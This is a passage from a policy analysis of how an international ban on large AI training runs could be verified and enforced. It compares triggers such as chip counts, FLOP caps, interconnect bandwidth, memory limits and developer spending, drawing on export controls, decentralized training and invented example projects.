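The EU's AI Act and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of AI models, but none creates a general register of chips. Export controls cover the chips themselves, but mainly at the point of sale. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that these controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after it is sold and to detect shipments through third countries, but the controls provide no means of doing either.

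Chips could report their own location. A trusted server would send a message that only a particular chip could answer correctly, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Several servers in different places could narrow the area.

Location tracking depends on a secret key inside the chip that the owner cannot copy. Scher and colleagues suggest adding it through firmware updates, perhaps bundled with security fixes that owners want anyway. They treat it as a supplement, useful mainly against smugglers and private owners, because owners could decline the update and the security of current chips would probably not withstand a determined government. A chip that stops responding may be in a secret data center or just switched off.

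### What chips can do and what people use them for

Even an accurate chip register would record computing capacity but not how it is used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so most of the computing power behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is listed under companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google's own total includes chips that train its Gemini models, run search and advertising, or are rented to outside customers. A register would therefore need to list users as well as owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems are available remotely, so a site's location doesn't show who is using it either.

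According to You, the leading developers hold less than half of all AI computing power. A low limit on chip numbers would cover many sites where nobody is training a frontier model.

The number of chips at a site is only a rough guide to what the site is doing. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run one copy. But a company with millions of users runs many copies at once, so a data center that serves customers can be as large as one that trains models. Both may use identical chips, and the operator can switch them between the two jobs. A monitor needs job logs or measurements of chip activity to tell training from serving customers.

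It is also hard to define which chips count as AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, but warn that better hardware and low-communication training could make consumer cards relevant. Epoch AI's count leaves out the specialized chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch thinks there are few of them.

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no sharp line between AI chips and other chips. Their treaty therefore covers any cluster above the limit whose chips someone could configure to train or run AI. This definition should last longer than a list of products, which would go out of date with each new design. But it is harder to apply, because a customs officer who can look up a model number may be unable to judge what an unfamiliar chip could do.

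### Registration needs less certainty than shutdown

A chip count, converted into H100-equivalents, is a good trigger for registration because the seller, the server maker and the data center can each confirm it, and it is available before training begins. If the count is somewhat too high, an owner fills in an unnecessary form or receives an unnecessary visit.

Shutting down a site is far more disruptive. At 50% utilization, 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, but the same chips might be running software for hospitals and thousands of businesses. If the owner has declared the site, the monitor should cut the power only after finding evidence of forbidden training or being refused an inspection.

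An undeclared cluster violates the draft treaty just by existing, whatever its chips are doing. An inspector inside the building can count the chips exactly, and that count is enough to justify switching them off until someone establishes their purpose.

National inventories will never be that precise. A 0.1% error in a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. Late paperwork or chips in transit could easily cause an error that large. Such a gap justifies a search, but it doesn't identify a site for the monitor to shut down.

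## Does interconnect bandwidth or memory belong in the definition?

Ten thousand AI chips spread across ten thousand offices look the same in a register as ten thousand in one hall, but only the chips in the hall could easily train a large model together. The difference is interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips or servers can exchange data. Regulators have tried to use it to identify hardware suited to such training. A more recent candidate criterion is memory, which limits the size of the model a set of chips can hold.

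### Why training needs fast links

Developers spread a training run over many chips in two ways. They give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the text, then average the changes the groups calculate. Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers also split each copy across several chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

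Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean over a household connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. If each group sends a 32-bit number for every weight and receives the averages back, one update takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

Training V3 took about 235,000 updates, so the exchange alone would last some 5,000 years.

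In a data center, an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its server, counting both directions. A common network link between servers carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second each way, or 100 gigabytes per second counting both directions. Developers therefore try to keep the chips that exchange the most data inside one server. A legal threshold has to specify which of these links it covers and whether it adds the two directions together.

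Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, even with data-center links, moving data would hold back training runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is twenty times the loosest cap in the proposed bans.

Few activities other than AI training need so much communication between processors. A cryptocurrency mine or a company that rents out gaming hardware can have thousands of processors with slow connections between them. A bandwidth condition, like the 100-gigabit clause in President Biden's executive order, seemed likely to exempt such owners. It is also easy to check before training starts, since manufacturers publish link speeds and an inspector can examine the network equipment.

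### The A800 and the H800

American export controls tested this idea. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The restriction covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip had to be able to transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, excluding its memory, according to the law firm ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). It also had to score at least 4,800 on an early version of total processing performance, the chip rating that the draft treaty uses.

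Nvidia then sold versions of its chips in China that calculated as fast as the originals but had slower links.

| Chip | Processing rating | Link speed, GB/s | Restricted under the 2022 rule | Restricted under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | No | Yes |

This was legal. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the link parameter.

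DeepSeek later reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. The run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the draft treaty's cap. At 40% utilization, those chips would need about seven weeks to complete it. DeepSeek's engineers compensated for the slower links partly by scheduling the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

By the time DeepSeek-V3 appeared in December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security had changed its rule. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau concluded that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, lists interconnect bandwidth as a parameter it removed. In the rule itself, however, the bureau told a commenter who had asked how to add up a chip's transfer rate that it "retains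 this parameter", even though the new control paragraphs contain no link speed.

Under the 2023 rule, the strictest controls apply to a data-center chip with a processing rating of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is the rating divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. A chip rated at 2,000 would fall under those controls if its silicon measured 300 square millimeters, giving a density of 6.7, but not if it measured 800, giving a density of 2.5. The bureau added the density test because a buyer could otherwise assemble the same total power from a larger number of small chips. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, describes the test as aimed at chiplets, small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer combines into one processor, which Chinese companies were eager to develop.

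Nvidia also designed its H20 chip to stay under the new limit. The H20 was rated at 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began. To get there, Nvidia had to cut about 85% of the H100's calculating speed, whereas the H800 had been as fast as the H100. Manufacturers can always design to a published number, so the number should measure something the forbidden activity requires. The H20 kept fast links and had more memory than a standard H100, which made it well suited to running models, and in April 2025 the American government began to require a license for it as well.

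The H800's interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second, tens of thousands of times faster than a household internet connection, so we can't conclude from the H800 that interconnect bandwidth is unimportant. The 2022 threshold was higher than a skilled developer needed. A lower threshold would have covered the H800, along with more hardware that has nothing to do with frontier training.

The larger mistake was to join the two conditions with "and", which exempted any chip that fell short on either. The executive order's trigger for clusters had the same structure. For a ban, it is safer to join the conditions with "or", as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does in defining a cluster. Slow links then don't exempt chips at the same site or working on the same job.

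### Export rules in 2026

Interconnect bandwidth remains in current American rules as a reporting requirement for exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China. A chip qualifies only if its processing rating is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions.

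Exporters must also state each chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use. An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment to confirm the specifications. Monitors of a ban could copy this arrangement, because it lets an outsider verify interconnect bandwidth and memory without trusting the manufacturer or seeing any AI model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that remotely provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing rating of 12 million, equal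 to about 760 H100s.

The bureau adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The Commerce Department's earlier proposal for cluster reporting used a fixed network speed. The new test depends on what the connection is for, so nobody can avoid it by designing a link just below a set speed. But inspectors can read a link's speed off the equipment, while they need records or testimony to show that two sites work as one. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how the aggregation works, which suggests its scope is not yet clear.

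### Training over slow links

Low-communication training further weakens the case for a bandwidth threshold. Groups of chips usually average their changes after every batch of text. In DiLoCo, an alternative that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for many batches before the groups combine their changes. The researchers found that groups could go up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts traffic about 500-fold. Later related methods also compress the messages or send them while the chips are calculating.

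The copies drift apart between exchanges, so combining them wastes some of the work, and more groups means more waste. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost as much, 10,000 groups would need

1.5^(log 10,000 / log 8) ≈ 6

times the compute of a single data center for the same result. This extends the measured pattern a very long way, so the real penalty could be quite different.

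Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because machines can work on separate tasks and don't need the latest version of the model. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on more than 800 machines. The machines attempting tasks used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

The largest decentralized pretraining runs that Epoch AI had found as of December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. They include Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience. Epoch AI estimates that these runs used about a thousand times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized training seems to reduce quality only modestly in practice. INTELLECT-1 scores about as well as a conventionally trained model from the same period with similar compute.

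The compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, and that used in frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in around five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the growth depends on someone supplying enough chips. It estimates that decentralized runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present compute, based on the size of past volunteer projects and the Bitcoin network, and does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

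For a strict ban, however, the relevant comparison is with the ban's compute cap rather than with the frontier. The top of Epoch AI's range is already 60% of the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The largest active network it found, Templar, runs at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s and would pass the cap in about 13 days. Drafters who would forbid only runs above 10^27 FLOP can probably ignore such networks for a few years, but MIRI, with its lower cap, cannot. Today's networks recruit contributors in public, so investigators enforcing a ban would know where to start looking.

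Large companies have a different reason to separate their chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects on the internet from companies that join several of their own data centers for one run, often because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Each of those sites would be among the easiest in the world to find, so a monitor's only difficulty would be counting them together.

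### Does decentralized training end compute thresholds?

Dean Ball argued in 2024 that interconnect bandwidth or memory might belong in the definition, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He already thought compute thresholds were useful only as a temporary way to get the biggest companies talking to the government, since cheaper computing and better algorithms soon make any fixed number outdated.

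Decentralized training also makes large runs harder to detect. If a developer can divide 10^26 operations among several sites, no single data center has to host a run large enough to attract attention. Rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers usually apply above some amount of compute, and each company sees only its own share. Ball expects the technique to improve because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it: companies short of electricity, start-ups and universities that want to pool their chips, and Chinese developers under export controls.

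Ball thinks millions of home computers are unlikely to train a frontier model. He was unsure whether a training run could span different companies' data centers or different types of chip, but Epoch AI has since become fairly confident that engineers can manage mixed and unreliable hardware.

Ball is right about triggers that apply to one building or one provider, but a cap on total training compute is different, because 10^26 operations spread across twelve buildings still count as 10^26. Splitting the work across sites also makes training less efficient, so a developer who splits it ends up with a weaker model at the cap than one who uses a single site. A monitor who registered the chips at the factory would still know how many exist, wherever their owners put them.

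Distributed training weakens the evidence connecting those chips to one run. Ansari notes that software that recognizes training from power and network use becomes less accurate when the work is spread across providers. Barnett lists distributed training among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates it as difficult to reverse. He suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but a competent adversary might evade detection, and progress in distributed training consists largely of sending less data. Governments could also lower the size threshold for monitoring, which would require much more intrusive inspections, or assign intelligence agencies to the search. The regime he describes would restrict research on both distributed training and better algorithms.

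Ball would draw the opposite conclusion. He compares attempts to control AI development to the war on drugs and thinks they would push much of the work out of sight. He wants governments to prepare society for advanced AI instead. His argument is against any ban, so it would apply whatever metric was used.

### What a memory limit would add

A 2026 study by Rahman found that cluster limits defined only by speed leave a gap for low-communication training. Barnett cites the study and suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as one response.

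Memory capacity determines how large a model a set of chips can hold. It is separate from memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast the chips can run that model. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters needs

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes

just to hold its weights. Training takes much more, because the chips must also store how each weight contributes to the error and a record of its recent changes. With a common method this comes to about 16 bytes per weight:

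100 billion × 16 bytes = 1.6 terabytes

before adding the intermediate results of the calculation.

In DiLoCo, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, so a memory limit on each cluster would cap the size of models trained this way. The limit would be less restrictive if developers split the model across sites, as Pluralis Research has done with a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines.

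A separate memory limit would account for memory, which H100-equivalents leave out. The H200, for example, gets the same rating as a standard H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A monitor could check memory about as easily as it could count chips, because the manufacturer fixes the amount when it packages the chip and a laboratory can test it.

Memory is a weak guide to capability. It limits a model's size, but small models keep improving. Developers can also store weights in fewer bits, so a fixed amount of memory holds a larger model than it used to. A memory limit would therefore need regular revision, as a FLOP cap would.

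A memory limit would also affect people who don't train models. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte. A hospital or law firm that runs such a model on its own machines to keep confidential records on site needs enough memory for the weights, plus more for the text being processed. Sixteen standard H100s have a total of 1.28 terabytes. If a treaty set its memory limit there, a university laboratory with twelve H200s would be within the speed limit but over the memory limit, at about 1.7 terabytes. The memory limit would also affect researchers who study the inner workings of open models and some scientists who run large simulations on AI chips.

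Drafters could exempt most of these users by setting the limit higher, but a cluster that can run the biggest open models can also train a smaller one, so a memory limit can't separate running models from training them. An owner who crosses the limit should therefore have to register the machines and perhaps admit an inspector, but should be free to keep using them in the meantime.

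## Which triggers work together, and for which kind of enforcement?

The metrics fail on different kinds of project, so a ban could use one to cover what another misses. Applying them all to the same five projects shows where they overlap and what they all miss. The projects are invented, and all run H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

### Five invented projects

In the first, a company trains a large new model on 100,000 chips for 90 days:

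100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

A more efficient company trains its model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips:

5 × 10^25 / (20,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 6.3 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 73 days

Another developer takes an existing model, which originally needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and puts it through reinforcement learning on 500 chips:

5 × 10^23 / (500 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

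A research group runs a thousand experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, or 10^24 in total. Each experiment fits on one server with eight H100s and takes under four days. With 40 servers (320 chips) in one building, the group finishes in about 91 days.

The last project is a data center that uses 100,000 H100s only to answer customers' requests, not to train models. In 90 days it performs 3.1 × 10^26 operations, the same number as the large training run.

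In the table, "yes" means the project sets off the trigger. The efficient company's methods are assumed to be six times as efficient as the large run's, so its 5 × 10^25 operations are equivalent to 3 × 10^26 of the large run's, and the two models are about equally capable.

| Trigger | Large run | Efficient run | Reinforcement learning | Experiments | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
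| More than 16 H100s in one place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster above 10^19 FLOP/s | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fast links between servers | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| 10^26 FLOP of training | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP of training | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 10^26 FLOP of effective compute | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
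| Pretraining loss as low as the large run's | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compute logged as capabilities work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The American states' threshold covers the large training run but not the smaller one that produced an equally capable model. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would cover both in this case, but it would also cover many more models.

Reinforcement learning on an existing model avoids nearly every trigger. California's rule would count the original and new training together, but the total is 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold. The European rule applies if the new training uses more than a third of the original training compute, and here it uses only a tenth. The only FLOP threshold that would cover the new training is one written specifically for existing models.

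The experiments are harder still, because a FLOP threshold applies to one run at a time and each experiment is a tenth of the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues against this way of counting, because developers can keep substantial parts of their work out of sight if regulators count only end-to-end training and ignore discarded branches. The draft treaty partly meets this objection by including large-scale searches for the best hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts, in its definition of a training run. Inspectors could therefore add up the thousand experiments and require approval for the total if all of them are variations on one model, but the definition doesn't treat experiments on unrelated ideas as a single run.

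A log of the company's compute would include the experiments, but an inspector might not notice them. They take about 700,000 chip-hours, while a company with 100,000 H100s has some 219 million available over the same 91 days. The experiments would be about 0.3% of that total, well within the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope auditors could achieve. An inspector would probably have to read the code or talk to the researchers to learn what the group was trying to find out.

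The customer-service site would cause a false alarm because it has as many chips as the large run, draws similar power and would look much the same in a satellite image. *A Narrow Path* would forbid it for its size alone, since its peak speed is about ten times the proposed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s. That speed limit would constrain the large run more than the proposal's cap on total FLOP. A licensed developer could legally train with 3.1 × 10^26 operations, but doing so on the biggest cluster the proposal allows, at 40% utilization, would take almost two and a half years.

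### What each reading can justify

Chip counts and cluster size suit registration and inspection because they are available early and are the only metrics in the table that cover all five projects. Such broad coverage would be a serious defect in a trigger for prohibition, but it is acceptable in one used only to choose which buildings to visit, since an inspector who finds a customer-service site has lost only a day.

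A FLOP total is suited to approving or prohibiting a declared run. It measures the activity the rule regulates, and the developer can calculate it in advance from the plan. The inspector can then check it against the number of chips and the time booked on them. The total does not help with an undeclared run, because the inspector has no plan to read, which is one reason a FLOP cap also needs a chip register.

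Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a "Compute Pause Button", compare the two styles of enforcement to income tax. Hardware that blocks an unauthorized run from starting is like an employer withholding some of the tax before the worker is paid, while fines and chip seizures are like the tax office collecting any shortfall later. The analogy makes the second method look more effective than it is, because collecting back taxes recovers the lost revenue, but seizing chips after a run has finished leaves the model in existence, possibly with copies elsewhere. This gives designers of a ban a strong reason to want controls that act automatically.

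Automatic shutdown needs a more reliable measurement than any other kind of enforcement, because nobody reviews the decision before the power goes off and an error does immediate damage. The metric therefore has to track the violation fairly closely. The monitor also has to take the measurement itself, since a developer who means to break the rule will report a false figure.

Chip counts alone are not close enough. Suppose that a treaty body has approved a new model that will take 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 500 H100s, half the cap of 10^24. The run needs 29 days. Software that knows only the number of chips has to assume they might be running at full speed, in which case they would reach the cap in

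10^24 / (500 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2.0 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days

The software would cut off an honest developer's run six days early, after only about 4 × 10^23 operations. If it also allowed for 8-bit arithmetic, it would cut off the run before the end of day 12. Using the developer's own figure of 40% would let the run finish, but then the shutdown would depend on the developer reporting that figure honestly. The monitor needs its own evidence of how heavily the chips are being used, from power meters, network equipment or counters on the chips.

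Under the draft treaty, losing the ability to monitor chips can also trigger a shutdown, with no numerical threshold involved. If the technical body concludes that its methods cannot give enough assurance about what a set of chips is doing, the chips must be powered off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. The treaty also allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Software can detect a loss of monitoring without any cooperation, such as when a camera goes dark or a sealed meter stops reporting.

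Cameras also break by accident, so operators would need a grace period for repairs, which should be shorter at larger sites. At a site with 1,000 H100s, a forbidden run would take 12 days to reach the cap, so repairs could take a week. With 100,000 H100s, it would take under three hours, so the operator would need backup instruments or would have to stop work almost immediately.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the fallback that makes the rest of the scheme dependable. When chips are together in a known facility, the operator can cut power to all of them from one point, whatever they are running. On this view, better verification mostly serves to make shutdown unnecessary, so that useful work continues and governments are more willing to sign. The argument is fair for facilities that inspectors control, but it doesn't apply to facilities they haven't found.

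As an intermediate option for the customer-service site, the treaty lets the technical body limit the links between chips, their speed, their memory bandwidth or the number formats they use, so that the site can run finished models but is poorly suited to training them. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 algorithms needs much more bandwidth than inference does, so slow cables would be a substantial obstacle to training. This measure weakens as training methods come to need less communication between chips, so inspectors should treat it as one safeguard among several.

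### How the parts of the draft treaty fit together

The treaty has separate provisions for each of the five projects. Its FLOP cap forbids the large run, at about 300 times the cap, and the efficient run, at 50 times. Inspectors don't have to judge how good either company's methods are, because both totals are far above the cap.

Inspectors can enforce the cap only on chips they know about, so the treaty adds chip tracking. It also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. These provisions also cover the customer-service site, which may stay open as long as inspectors can confirm that it runs only permitted models.

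Barnett explains that this permission assumes existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If one were, small clusters able to run it would also need monitoring.

The separate limit on post-training, set at 10^23 FLOP, forbids the reinforcement-learning project, which uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Without this limit, the inspectors could approve the project because it is under the general cap.

The treaty requires approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the technical body may test the resulting models. If this year's models at 10^23 FLOP perform like last year's at 10^24, then algorithms or data are still improving despite the restrictions, and the thresholds have to come down. These tests would replace some of the evidence about algorithmic progress that is lost when larger models are banned.

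Research restrictions are the only part of the treaty that covers the thousand experiments if they test unrelated ideas. The treaty restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. It includes chip designs because a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. A division of the technical body would decide which of the restricted research governments must monitor and which they must ban.

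Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in algorithms as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A comparable invention made in secret would suddenly make a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP equivalent to one of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and tracking the models in the monitored band would provide no warning.

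Inspectors would monitor research by interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing auditors in organizations such as former AI companies. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, whom intelligence agencies could plausibly track. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and they would be much harder to track. All of this assumes that people, not AI systems, do the research.

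The parts also depend on one another. In Barnett's analysis, a failure to track existing chips makes better algorithms more dangerous by leaving more unmonitored hardware to use them on, though it doesn't produce those algorithms. Failed research restrictions can lead directly to better algorithms and better distributed training, and both mean that inspectors have to look for smaller clusters.

The draft looks weakest on enforcement. If a government suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection, and the country concerned must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete most of a forbidden run in that time. The ordinary procedure for raising a concern allows five days for an explanation, in which time the same cluster could reach the cap four times. Inspections on suspicion can deter a large hidden project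 or limit what it does next, but they may well come too late to prevent its first run.

The Council also has to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both countries verify independently with their own intelligence agencies, and each could at least learn something from the other's refusal of an inspection.

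### A ban with fewer parts

The Pause Button proposal is simpler, with one ceiling of 10^25 FLOP and no monitored band, separate limit for existing models or ban on research. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a single number because it makes a clear and consistent trigger. They would keep interconnect bandwidth and memory speed for secondary checks, since these help show how much training a system can do in practice but vary too much between systems to be the main trigger.

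Applied to the five projects, the ceiling stops the large run and the efficient one. It permits the reinforcement learning and the experiments. What happens to the customer-service site depends on how the hardware enforces the rule. The authors suggest tamper-proof FLOP caps, and a cap that merely counted operations, without distinguishing training from inference, would shut the site down in

10^25 / (100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

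Engineers would have to design the meter to detect training, which brings back part of the complexity that using a single number was supposed to avoid.

The proposal responds to better algorithms by lowering the compute limit. An expert panel would monitor a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. This is sensible, but the panel can react only after someone has trained the more efficient model. The draft treaty tries to prevent the improvement itself, which would restrict scientific freedom much more.

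The larger omission is the detection of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the eight proposals against a list of detection measures, such as satellite surveillance, power monitoring and whistleblower protection, and found none of them in the Pause Button paper or Aguirre's proposal. Both include ways to track chips, so they would work better for new hardware than for chips already in private hands.

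A simpler agreement is still easier to negotiate. A government can explain a single compute ceiling to its public and enforce it at the largest sites fairly soon, while research restrictions would take years to define and would meet fierce resistance. The ceiling alone is a reasonable first stage, but as a permanent arrangement it would allow too much work toward AGI below the limit.

### Triggers based on the developer

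Regulators can also look at who is doing the work. California's SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a revenue test of $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. According to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which meet both conditions. A California State Assembly analysis calls this a very light-touch approach.

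In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would drop the compute test. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say lawmakers could instead count spending on compute alone or combine several tests.

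One argument for a trigger based on a developer's spending is that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed an AI bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below that threshold. A spending trigger would still have covered OpenAI. Regulators using a spending trigger also don't have to decide whether to count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, or how to count compute for a model that keeps learning after release.

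Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many of the risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret or let an insider sabotage its safety systems, and dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of something the bank does, rather than to drug makers, whose pills don't usually change after they leave the factory.

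They also argue that a law applying only to models with proven dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. A trigger based on compute or spending doesn't create that incentive.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argued that spending on a model tracks its performance less closely than training compute does, and that many alternatives to compute can be measured only after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid the second problem by including planned spending. SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, so a new company that had raised several billion dollars and sold nothing could carry out the large run without becoming a large frontier developer. The sample statute would cover that company from the start.

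Spending and revenue don't show which of the five projects a company is carrying out. If a company over the $1 billion line ran all five, the law would cover everything it did, including the experiments that the FLOP thresholds miss, but the law would cover none of the projects if the company were below the line. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, even the large run would cost only around $300 million, and the efficient one $50 million.

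For a domestic law, that is mostly a strength. Regulators have few experts and want them to concentrate on the leading companies, and they can learn a lot about the risks without covering every company. The country already has company registers, audited accounts and courts that can penalize a false statement. Legislators can also change the threshold later. California is still settling how its law will work in practice, and Ziosi and co-authors list which companies to cover among the most important choices.

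A global ban must stop an activity whoever carries it out, so revenue and spending are weak triggers for it. A military laboratory has no revenue, and a government can give its researchers chips and electricity without recording a market price. The same sum also buys different amounts of work in different countries. Better algorithms reduce the money a dangerous project needs, so any exemption for small developers would grow more dangerous each year.

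Facts about the developer can still help a ban's inspectors decide where to look first. The draft treaty, for example, places auditors inside former AI companies, whose staff know how to train frontier models, but applies the same FLOP limits to everyone.
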